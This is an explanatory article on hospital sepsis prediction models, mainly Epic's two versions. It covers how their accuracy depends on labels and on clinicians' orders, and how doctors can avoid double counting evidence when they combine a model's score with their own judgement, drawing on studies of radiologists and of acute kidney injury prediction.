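The label may also come late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started them 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the current international definition of sepsis. A model that predicts that moment five hours ahead could still alert two hours after clinicians would have started treatment.

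Training then finds the combination of inputs that best predicts the label. Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk. The penalty keeps weights small unless the data clearly support larger ones. Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110, and training adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier trees. Trees can capture combinations of inputs, such as a low blood pressure that matters mainly when lactate is high. Hospitals can retrain version 2 on their own patients. Dutta and colleagues did so with about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, keeping the inputs and structure that Epic had set.

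The finished model produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, so a hospital has to work out from its own records which score should trigger an alert.

### Scores that move when the patient has not changed

A small hypothetical model shows how the score can change while the patient's condition stays the same. It starts at −4 and adds points for entries in the record.

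| In the record | Points |
|---|---|
| Heart rate above 100 | 0.8 |
| Mean pressure below 70 mmHg, or a vasopressor running | 0.9 |
| Lactate above 2 mmol/L in the last six hours | 0.5 |
| Blood cultures ordered | 0.9 |
| Antibiotics ordered | 1.1 |

If the total is s, then

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

At 08:00 the woman has the first three items, so s is −1.8 and her predicted risk is 14%. Suppose her doctor orders blood cultures at 08:15, which raises the predicted risk to 29%, and antibiotics at 08:30, which raises it to 55%. Her heart rate, blood pressure and lactate have not changed since 08:00. A colleague who sees only the score might think she is getting worse fast.

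The score can also fall while she gets worse. Her 06:00 lactate drops out of the six-hour window just after noon. If the new result doesn't reach the record until 12:20, a score calculated at 12:15 includes no lactate. Her estimated risk then falls to 43%, even though the lactate in the sample at the laboratory is 4.4 mmol/L, almost twice the earlier value.

If a nurse charts late and enters three sets of observations at once, an hour of gradual change can also look like a jump. Before reacting to a sudden change in the score, a doctor should find out which input changed and when it was measured.

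### What an order reveals

The points for blood cultures in the invented model have a real basis, because doctors order tests when they are worried and are often right to be. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether a patient had the test was associated with three-year survival, regardless of the result. The timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where the researchers could compare the two.

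The timing of a blood test is informative because hospitals collect most blood early in the morning, so that results are ready for doctors' rounds three or four hours later, as *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains. A sample taken at another hour more often means that someone was concerned. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) report that patients with a normal white blood cell count from an unusual hour had lower three-year survival, on average, than patients with an abnormal count.

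A lactate order can work the same way. On an ordinary ward, doctors seldom measure lactate in patients who look well, so the order itself is evidence of sepsis, even before the laboratory has analysed the sample. It is weaker evidence in an ICU that measures lactate with every routine blood gas.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could perform with such clues alone. They used billing records from 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals. Their models had the patients' demographic details, some facts about the admission and a list of the first day's charges. The list might show two troponin tests, but not their results. The AUROC for predicting death in hospital was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full medical records. For predicting a stay of a week or more, the figures were 0.82 and 0.86.

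The comparison is rough because the published model came from two hospitals and different patients. Sicker patients also receive more tests and drugs, so a bill does contain information about how ill someone is. The experiment shows that a model can reach a high AUROC from clinicians' actions, but not that every accurate model does so. *Predicting Adverse Outcomes for Febrile Patients in the Emergency Department* describes a model that used even less information, only which tests doctors had ordered, without results, vital signs or age.

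The source of a score's accuracy matters a great deal when the score is used as a warning, though hardly at all when it is used to plan beds. If the score rises because a doctor suspects sepsis, she may mistake a reflection of her own suspicion for a second opinion. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe another problem that can arise when a doctor tests for a serious disease and rules it out after a normal result. The score may stay high because the test order is still in the record, and she may then order more tests to explain it.

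### Version 1 and the antibiotics

Version 1 of the Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor, so a prescription for suspected sepsis could raise the patient's sepsis score. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy depended on scores calculated after staff had begun to act. They analysed 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, using the highest score each patient had reached by each of three moments. The earliest was clinician recognition, when orders such as antibiotics, cultures, lactate tests or intravenous fluids showed that staff already suspected sepsis.

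| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Up to the time the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Up to clinician recognition | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Version 1 ranked patients no better than chance before recognition, although an evaluation that used the whole stay would have made it look like a good model. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, staff had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria, and the first order was most often for lactate. The middle row therefore includes many scores from patients whose doctors were already investigating or treating them.

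Another reason for the final drop is that less data is available early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues checked this with their own simple model, which used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while version 1's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of version 1's drop may therefore reflect the harder task, and the rest is consistent with version 1 relying on orders.

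Epic defended the model. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published evidence that it benefited patients. Both findings could be true, because an alert that comes after the first lactate order might still lead to earlier antibiotics, even though it detects nothing new.

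### Version 2 in four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four American health systems. Sepsis developed in 7,401 of them, or 3.3%. Each health system had adapted the model to its own past patients before switching it on. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold to give a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
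|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinician recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Evaluations per true case over four hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37. A score of 30 would be well above the threshold in Michigan, just above it in Oregon and below it in the other two systems, so a doctor who changes hospitals has to relearn which scores are worrying.

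At these thresholds, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis. The model ranked patients better at MetroHealth than in Oregon, but its PPV was lower at MetroHealth because sepsis was much rarer there. Its AUROC was lowest at the two sites that consisted only of a large specialist hospital. Patients there stayed longer and more often developed sepsis after admission, which the researchers think is harder to predict than sepsis that began before admission.

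When only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis were counted, version 2's AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, a much smaller drop than version 1's. In the cases it detected, the median warning time before recognition was between 1.4 and 7.1 hours. Wong and colleagues also ran version 1 silently on the same patients. Version 1 did worse than version 2 both before sepsis onset, when its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and before recognition, so easier patients do not explain the improvement.

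It is still unclear how much version 2 depends on staff's suspicions. Wong and colleagues write that it addressed the earlier concerns about method, including the use of antibiotics. But Dutta and colleagues list medicines given among its inputs, and Epic provides full details of its development only to customers. Staff may also become suspicious before the first order that researchers count. For example, a worried nurse might check the patient's breathing rate more often, or a doctor might ask for a scan.

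Staff at all four sites could see the alerts, and an alert may have led some of them to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis. The alert itself would then have made those patients more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch to version 2, so this effect was probably small, although version 1 had already been raising alerts and could have had the same effect.

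### From flagged patients to alerts

The PPVs of 13% to 26% count each patient once, but staff may see a new score every 15 minutes, so Wong and colleagues also checked whether sepsis followed within four hours of each score above the threshold. It did for only 2% to 4% of those scores. Staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores to find one true case. The range was 21 to 35 over 12 hours and 4 to 8 over the whole stay.

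A model can produce many false alerts even for a patient it correctly flags. Suppose a man's score rises above the threshold two hours after he arrives and stays there until he develops sepsis at hour 20. The model has by then produced 72 high scores. Evaluation by patient counts this as one success, while evaluation by score counts the 16 scores from the last four hours as successes and the other 56 as false alarms. Evaluation by patient suits a hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch, but evaluation by score is closer to the experience of a nurse who sees repeated alerts.

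Hospitals can silence repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. A more serious drawback is that an early false alarm could mute the alert that would have come shortly before sepsis began. Tuttle and colleagues tested the standard version 2, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, with an alert threshold of 25. Counted by patient, the AUROC was 0.86, with about 6 false alerts for each true one. Counted by score, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one, enough to make staff stop paying attention. With an eight-hour silence, the AUROC dropped to 0.53.

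Tuttle and colleagues' study, a preprint from a single regional system, reports a much lower AUROC by score than the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found over four hours. Local retraining may account for part of the gap, and the method probably matters too. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so the fact that sepsis is most common soon after arrival did not raise the figure.

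### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues ran their retrained copy of version 2 on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in 2024, without showing anyone the scores. They compared the scores with each of three definitions of sepsis. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, which also supplied the training labels. American hospitals report their quality of care under SEP-1, which requires signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. Public health agencies use the Adult Sepsis Event, which looks for sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

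| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at a balanced threshold | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The same model, tested on the same patients, can have an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85 depending on how sepsis is defined. The model ranks patients best under SEP-1, but its PPV is lower than under Sepsis-3, partly because SEP-1 counts fewer than half as many cases. The warning time also varies because each definition dates the onset of sepsis from a different event. Under Sepsis-3, the balanced threshold was a score of 9, which caught 82.4% of cases and flagged 21.2% of all encounters. No threshold gave a PPV above 50%.

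To see how the model performed before staff acted, the team also tested it using only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order. The AUROC under Sepsis-3 did not fall. This offers limited reassurance, because the study counted Sepsis-3 as starting at the first culture or antibiotic, so the restriction can only have removed a few scores.

Keeping only the scores from before the first lactate order had a much larger effect, lowering the AUROC under Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. The model may have been using the order or its result as a predictor. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises PPV across levels of sensitivity, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that sepsis was more common among the patients left in the comparison. They may also have been more alike, and therefore harder to rank. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance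 did not degrade significantly before clinical recognition, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in AUROC before the first lactate order.

Any AUROC for a whole hospital also overstates how well the model works in the ICU. In this study, 68.1% of patients went home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to rank below someone with sepsis. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in the ICU, where many patients already have abnormal vital signs and failing organs.

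## Combining a score with laboratory values it has already used

An intensivist who gets a sepsis alert can usually see the patient's lactate on the same screen. If the lactate is high, how much the alert and the blood test support each other depends on whether the model behind the alert has already used that lactate.

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic, and it is simplest with odds. The odds of a condition are its probability divided by the probability of not having it, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is

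odds after a finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the share of patients with the condition who have the finding, divided by the share of patients without the condition who have it. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

At the Michigan site in Wong and colleagues' study, 4.1% of patients developed sepsis, and the Epic model's alert had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83%. The alert's likelihood ratio is therefore 0.60/0.17, or about 3.5. An alert raises the odds of sepsis from 0.043 to 0.151, which is a risk of 13%. This risk is the alert's positive predictive value, and it covers the patient's whole stay rather than the next few hours.

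Suppose the patient's lactate is high and a high lactate has a likelihood ratio of 3. (The lactate ratios here are invented for illustration.) If the lactate were independent of the alert, the odds would rise to 0.453 and the risk to 31%. But suppose the model has already used the lactate, and a high lactate has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 once the alert is taken into account. The odds are then 0.181 and the risk is 15%. A doctor who arrives at 31% has counted the lactate twice, once as part of the alert and once on its own.

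### Where the evidence goes

An invented group of 10,000 patients shows how a ratio of 3 can shrink to 1.2.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 410 | 9,590 | 4.1% |
| High lactate | 221 | 1,726 | 11.4% |
| Flagged by the alert | 246 | 1,630 | 13.1% |
| Flagged, high lactate | 177 | 978 | 15.3% |
| Flagged, normal lactate | 69 | 652 | 9.6% |

Among all patients, 54% of those with sepsis have a high lactate, compared with 18% of the others, which gives the ratio of 3. Among flagged patients, the shares are 72% and 60%. A high lactate helped trigger many of the false alarms, so it barely distinguishes them from the true ones. A normal lactate is still mildly reassuring in a flagged patient, because something else must have triggered the alert.

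Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the findings are conditionally independent. Among patients with sepsis, those with a high lactate must be as likely to be flagged as the rest, and the same must be true among patients without sepsis. According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, this assumption is reasonable only for tests based on different biology, such as examining tissue by eye and looking for a microbe's genetic material. A lactate result and an alert calculated partly from it do not meet this condition.

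The remaining ratio is above 1 here because an alert shows only that the score passed a threshold. If the doctor can see the score, and it is an accurate probability from a model that made full use of the lactate, the remaining ratio is exactly 1 and the lactate adds nothing. Real models may use lactate crudely. The small points model described earlier adds 0.5 for any lactate above 2 mmol/L, so it treats 2.1 and 9 the same, and the doctor can still learn something from the actual value. If a model gives lactate too much weight, the remaining ratio can be below 1.

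Doctors will rarely know this ratio. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, which deals with a bowel cancer test done twice, suggests trying a range of correlations when there are no data on the real one. With remaining ratios of 1, 1.2, 2 and 3, the flagged patient's risk would be 13%, 15%, 23% and 31%. A doctor who knows that the model uses lactate should use an estimate near the bottom of that range.

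Clinicians can make the same mistake with repeated alerts. Treating four alerts in an hour as fresh evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3.5, would raise the estimated risk from 4.1% to 87%. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains that repeating a test leads towards the right diagnosis as long as the results stay conditionally independent. Scores calculated 15 minutes apart don't meet this condition because they share nearly all their inputs.

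A doctor can also count her own suspicion twice. In the points model, the orders for cultures and antibiotics alone raised the woman's estimated risk from 14% to 55%. If her doctor then raises the estimate further because the woman looks septic, she is adding an impression that the orders already reflect.

### Three markers, one cause

At noon the woman's lactate, troponin and creatinine were all raised. Suppose each result alone has a likelihood ratio of 3 for sepsis. If we treat them as independent, their combined ratio is 27, which would increase a 13% risk to 80%.

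Now suppose that all three rise for one reason, poor blood flow. Say that 40% of patients with sepsis have poor flow, compared with 10% of patients without it. With poor flow, each marker has an 84% chance of being high, and with normal flow a 4% chance, whether or not the patient has sepsis. The ratio for one high marker is

(0.4 × 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.04) / (0.1 × 0.84 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 0.36 / 0.12 = 3.

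The ratio is 3.9 for two high markers and 4.0 for three. The risk rises to 38%, not 80%. The ratio can never exceed 4, however many such markers the laboratory measures, because they can at most prove that blood flow is poor, and poor flow is only four times as common in patients with sepsis as in those without it.

Her real results would not fit this model exactly. Lactate and creatinine can also rise without poor flow, so the three markers together may be somewhat stronger evidence than the model implies. But if her low blood pressure contributed to the alert, the alert is also partly evidence of poor flow, and even a factor of 4 on top of it is too high.

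*Honey authenticity*, a paper on the forensic testing of honey, describes a cautious rule of counting only one of two strongly correlated findings. Counting only her lactate would give a risk of 31%, which is much closer to the 38% in the example than 80% is. The rule is easy to apply at the bedside, where clinicians don't have time to estimate correlations.

Either septic shock or a heart attack could have caused her poor blood flow, so the likelihood ratio between them may be close to 1.

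### Information missing from the score

The opposite mistake is to ignore a result because the model normally uses it, even though the model has not received it yet. In the earlier example, the 12:15 score included no lactate and gave the woman a risk of 43%. Suppose the laboratory phones the result through at 12:16. Her doctor is right to count it. In that model, a lactate above 2 multiplies the odds by 1.65, so the risk becomes 55%. By 12:30 the software has included the result, and the screen also shows 55%. If the doctor now adds the lactate again, the estimate rises to 67%, although no new information has arrived since the phone call.

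A model that carries old values forward would have used her 06:00 lactate of 2.3 to calculate the 12:15 score, so only the rise to 4.4 would be new. To decide how much to add to the score, the doctor needs to know which lactate the model used as well as when the score was calculated.

Other information may reach the record late or not at all.

| Known at the bedside | In the woman's case | What it affects |
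|---|---|---|
| Examination | Her abdomen has become rigid | The probability of sepsis |
| History | The surgeon had trouble joining the bowel | The probability of sepsis |
| Treatment just given | A painkiller, not yet charted, ten minutes before her pressure fell | The meaning of the low pressure |
| Her wishes | She does not want another operation | What to do at a given probability |

Some of this information also overlaps with the score. Cold hands suggest poor blood flow, which may already have changed her lactate and blood pressure. The surgeon's account is more valuable because almost nothing in the charted numbers could substitute for it.

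Her wishes affect which treatments are worth considering, but they should not alter the estimate, because they do not make sepsis more or less likely. The team might operate on another patient with a 40% risk of a leaking bowel but treat her, at the same risk, with antibiotics and drainage through the skin.

### The broken leg

In the 1950s, the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of missing information. An equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this will disregard the equation. A 90% chance is the same as odds of 9 to 1. If a fresh fracture is 500 times as common among people who stay at home as among those who go, Bayes' rule lowers the chance to about 2%.

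Meehl nevertheless argued that people should usually combine data by formula instead of by judgement. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) credits him with making this choice a central question in applied psychology. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the 1996 preface to his book, where he wrote that clinicians' informal predictions were more accurate in no more than 5% of 136 studies. Many of the other studies were close to ties, but a tie also favours the formula if it is cheaper and quicker.

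Formulas do well partly because they always produce the same result from the same numbers, whereas a tired doctor may not. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even formulas without optimal weights could outperform clinical intuition at predicting one number from others.

The broken leg is a narrow exception because it is rare, easy to verify and almost decisive. Meehl worried that clinicians who are free to override a formula see broken legs too often. A real one in the ICU would be a blood pressure sensor fixed too high above the patient's heart, which makes the readings falsely low. A doctor who finds this should disregard a score that used those readings. A feeling that the patient "doesn't look right" may be correct, but it is ordinary evidence and should shift the estimate only as far as such feelings have proved reliable.

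Critics questioned whether a frequency in a group applies to an individual at all. Gordon Allport, another psychologist, argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. Meehl later replied with the example of a prisoner who must choose which of two revolvers will be fired at him once, one holding a single bullet and the other five. Everyone would agree that the choice matters, even though there is only one shot. This seems a good answer to the general objection, but Allport's point is still relevant to choosing which group to use. The 13% above comes from all the emergency and hospital patients at one centre, and a woman in intensive care two days after bowel surgery started with a higher risk than most of them.

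Another reply is that the experiments put experts in artificial conditions. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* compares Meehl's tradition with research suggesting that people judge well in the situations they usually meet, and raises the possibility that the earlier experiments didn't test those situations. Intensive care only partly supports this reply. A doctor who gives fluid sees the blood pressure respond within minutes and can learn from it, but one who gives antibiotics for suspected sepsis may never find out whether the patient needed them.

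### Adding two estimates

A hospital need not choose between the doctor and the formula. It could combine their estimates as a weighted sum:

combined log-odds = a + w₁ × model's log-odds + w₂ × clinician's log-odds.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. The hospital would fit the constant a and the two weights to data from past patients for whom it has both estimates and the outcome.

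Suppose the starting risk is 4.1%, the model gives 13%, and a doctor who has not seen the score says 20%. If the two estimates used entirely separate evidence and weighed it correctly, both weights should be 1. Both estimates include the starting risk, so the constant removes one copy of it. The log-odds sum to −1.89 − 1.39 + 3.15 = −0.13, a risk of 47%. This is far above either estimate because different evidence raised each one from 4.1%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a rare disease for which neither the doctor's evidence nor the model's is enough to justify treatment, but the two together are.

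If the model and the doctor have used the same facts and differ only through random error, averaging their estimates makes more sense. With weights of one half each and no constant, the combined risk is 16%. The same pair of estimates can therefore justify a risk of 16% or 47%, depending on how much evidence they share.

Averaging two estimates helps because their errors may partly cancel. If both are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is √((1 + ρ)/2) times that of either estimate. This is 71% when the errors are uncorrelated, 87% at a correlation of 0.5, and 95% at 0.8, where a second estimate adds very little. Doctors and models share errors when the same misleading input affects both, such as a creatinine level diluted by several litres of fluid.

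If one estimate is less accurate than the other, correlation between their errors can remove any benefit of including it. If the doctor's typical error is one and a half times the model's, the best weight for the doctor's estimate falls as the correlation rises, and reaches zero at two thirds. The same would be true of a model less accurate than the doctor.

Without weights set from data, each doctor sets them informally. To find the right weights, a hospital would have to ask doctors to estimate a probability before seeing the score, which is not part of normal charting. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis*, a study of children in emergency departments, reports likelihood ratios for its models but leaves combining them with clinical judgement to future research.

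### Do doctors allow for the overlap?

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and used a slider to give the probability of each abnormality. Sometimes they also received an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had used only the X-ray, so the radiologists could also see most of its information. Some radiologists read the same case with and without the AI, either in succession or at least two weeks apart, so the team could measure how much the AI's prediction changed each estimate.

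Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Their estimates improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and got worse when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

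To explain this, the team fitted an equation much like the weighted sum above:

reported log-odds = b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + d × radiologist's own log-odds.

A radiologist who applied Bayes' rule perfectly would have b and d equal to 1, and would use the AI's likelihood ratio conditional on what the radiologist had already seen. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. They also behaved as if that evidence were independent of their own, although the two overlapped.

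These errors can partly offset each other. Suppose a radiologist's own estimate is 20%, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 5 taken alone but only 1.2 given what the radiologist has seen. The correct answer is 23%. Using the full ratio of 5 would double count the shared evidence and give 56%, while the fitted equation gives 31%. Giving the AI little weight reduces the error here, but the estimate is still too high.

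Ignoring the overlap can also push an estimate in the wrong direction. If an abnormality is present in 15% of patients, an AI probability of 30% is, taken alone, evidence for it. But a radiologist who has noticed a suspicious shadow might have expected the AI to give 70% if the shadow were the abnormality, so 30% should lower the radiologist's estimate. In the experiment, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, whereas correct updating would on average have lowered them.

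The radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was there. This does not fit one explanation Agarwal and colleagues considered, that radiologists never revise downwards, perhaps because they fear being blamed for a missed finding. The conclusion about overlap is less certain than the average effects, because it depends on a comparison of statistical models that the team had not registered in advance. The study also measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five specialists, not with what later happened to the patient. The effect varied a lot around the average, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI.

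*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports another experiment on updating beliefs with AI recommendations, in which people also gave the AI too little weight. Amin and colleagues link the neglect of overlap to earlier laboratory work by Enke and Zimmermann, in which people combining several sources treated them as more independent than they were. Doctors are therefore probably not unusual in this respect.

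The harm from double counting depends on how much the score overlaps with what the person already knows. In Amin and colleagues' mathematical model, advice helps if its new information improves decisions more than people's errors in using it worsen them. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps a person who double counts. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes that person's decisions worse, and only a much better one helps. With high overlap, a person assisted by AI never does best, so the choice is between the person alone and the AI alone. These results assume that people never learn to correct for the overlap, though training might help them do so.

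A score built mainly from laboratory values and vital signs that the intensivist has already read could fall in the range where double counting does harm. But the X-ray experiment is only indirect evidence about intensive care. Its radiologists spent almost three minutes on each patient and stated a probability every time, whereas an intensivist may glance at a score between other tasks. Unlike an X-ray, a streaming score also changes while the clinician is thinking.

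Doctors may also behave differently after months of real use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used AI in practice to look for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries. Their disagreements with the AI fell sharply and then levelled off, perhaps because they had learned when to trust it or had stopped checking it. They also accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones, so a single weight on the AI's evidence may not describe how they used it.

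Intensivists may be able to identify the information they share with an algorithm more easily than radiologists can. A radiologist and an AI reading the same image cannot list exactly what they both used, but the inputs to a sepsis score have names and times, so a doctor could check whether the noon lactate was among them. However, the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues treated the AI's predictions as independent evidence even though they had been told that it used only the X-ray.

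## Whether clinician and model together beat either alone

Even if doctors double count some of the evidence in a score, they may still predict better with it than without it. Testing whether they also predict better than the model alone requires three sets of predictions for the same patients: the doctor's alone, the model's alone, and the doctor's after seeing the model's. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as joint predictions that contain less error than either the doctor's or the model's alone. Most studies in intensive care have only compared the doctor alone with the model alone.

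### Doctors against the AKIpredictor

*Machine learning versus physicians' prediction of acute kidney injury* (Flechet, Falini and colleagues, 2019) reports an early direct comparison. The study followed 252 adults in five ICUs of a university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, in May and June 2018. None had acute kidney injury (AKI) on arrival, but 30 (12%) developed stage 2 or 3 AKI within a week. The AKIpredictor, an online machine-learning tool, calculated each patient's risk of this using data from admission, the first morning and 24 hours after admission. At about the same times, doctors who had not been shown the model's predictions gave a yes or no, a probability and a level of confidence.

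The clinicians and the model used much of the same evidence. By the first morning, the model was using creatinine, bilirubin, the highest lactate and the APACHE II score. It also used whether staff had suspected sepsis on admission, which was itself a clinician's judgement.

| | Admission | First morning | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with both predictions | 120 | 187 | 89 |
| AUROC, doctors | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
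| AUROC, model | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Average delay of doctors' answers | 68 minutes | 140 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Thresholds with net benefit, doctors | 0–26% | 0–10%, 90–96% | most of 0–67%, 80–100% |
| Thresholds with net benefit, model | 0–74% | 0–48% | 0–50% |

None of the differences in AUROC was statistically significant, but there were too few cases to detect anything except a large difference. The published sensitivity and PPV imply that only about 8 of the 89 patients in the last column developed severe AKI.

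The doctors also had more time, because the researchers accepted answers up to three hours late. All the admission answers and 97% of the first-morning answers came after the model's time point. A doctor who answers more than two hours late may have seen another blood result and will know how much urine the patient has passed since. The model was also at a disadvantage because its developers had trained it on AKI defined by creatinine alone, whereas the study also counted low urine output. These differences may explain the doctors' slightly higher AUROCs.

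Senior doctors ranked patients by risk better than junior doctors at every time point, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 after 24 hours. Confident predictions were more accurate than hesitant ones on admission (0.85 compared with 0.74) and after 24 hours, but not on the first morning. Flechet and colleagues suggest that doctors might consult the model when unsure, and that it could alert senior doctors, who supervise many patients, to those at risk.

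### Why the model had more net benefit

The last two rows of the table measure how useful the predictions would be for deciding whom to treat. Net benefit is calculated from the numbers of true and false positives:

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p),

where n is the number of patients and p is the risk at which one would act. A doctor who would give a drug at a risk of 20% accepts four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive counts for a quarter of a true positive. For a harmless precaution p is low, and for a toxic drug it is high. Predictions are useful at a given threshold only if their net benefit is higher than that of treating everyone and also above zero, which is the net benefit of treating no one.

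Two sets of predictions can have the same AUROC and very different net benefit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will develop AKI, and a doctor and a model both identify the same 200 as higher risk. Of these, 70 develop AKI, as do 30 of the other 800. The model estimates the two groups' risks at 35% and 4%, close to the observed rates, while the doctor estimates them at 60% and 20%.

| Treat if risk is at least | Model treats | Model's net benefit per 1,000 | Doctor treats | Doctor's net benefit per 1,000 |
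|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 200 | 47 | 1,000 | −59 |
| 25% | 200 | 27 | 200 | 27 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 200 | −60 |

At a threshold of 15%, the doctor treats everyone, including 800 patients whose real risk is about 4%. At 50%, the doctor treats 200 patients whose real risk is 35%, while using the model's estimates would correctly lead to treating nobody. The doctor's and the model's estimates do equally well at 25% because both put the 200 patients above that threshold and the 800 below it.

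Similarly, doctors in Leuven ranked patients well but overestimated their risk, so on the first morning their predictions were hardly more useful than treating everyone. After 24 hours, the doctors' predictions were useful up to a higher risk threshold than the model's, although the model had the higher net benefit at most thresholds up to 50%. The upper ends of all these ranges are uncertain because there were so few patients.

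Staff at another Belgian hospital overestimated the risk of death. In *PREMIUMS*, a study of 602 patients, Depauw, Bogaert and colleagues (2022) asked ICU doctors and nurses in Ghent for predictions within a day of admission. On average, the staff put the risk of dying in the ICU at 15.1%, but 8.5% of the patients died there.

Overestimating the risk of AKI does little harm at present, because prevention mostly means maintaining circulation and avoiding drugs that damage the kidneys, which is reasonable even for low-risk patients. Overestimation would matter more if a toxic or expensive treatment became available, or if researchers wanted to enrol only high-risk patients in a trial.

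### Adding the two predictions together

Flechet and colleagues also combined the doctors' probabilities with the model's in a logistic regression, much like the weighted sum of log-odds described earlier. The combination ranked patients no better than the doctors did alone, but it was better calibrated and had net benefit over a wider range of thresholds at all three time points. The results were similar for junior doctors' predictions and for predictions made with low or medium confidence.

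Some of this improvement may not come from the model. Fitting a regression corrects estimates that are too high on average, so a regression on the doctors' probabilities alone would also have improved their calibration. The team compared the combination with the doctors' uncorrected estimates, so the comparison doesn't show how much the model contributed. If the team also fitted and tested the regression on the same patients, which seems likely in such a small study, the combination will look better than it would on new patients.

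No doctor saw the model's predictions, so the regression also shows only what a statistician could do with both sets of predictions. A doctor who estimated a risk of 30% and then saw the model's estimate of 8% might lower hers, keep it, or look for something the model did not account for.

### Later comparisons

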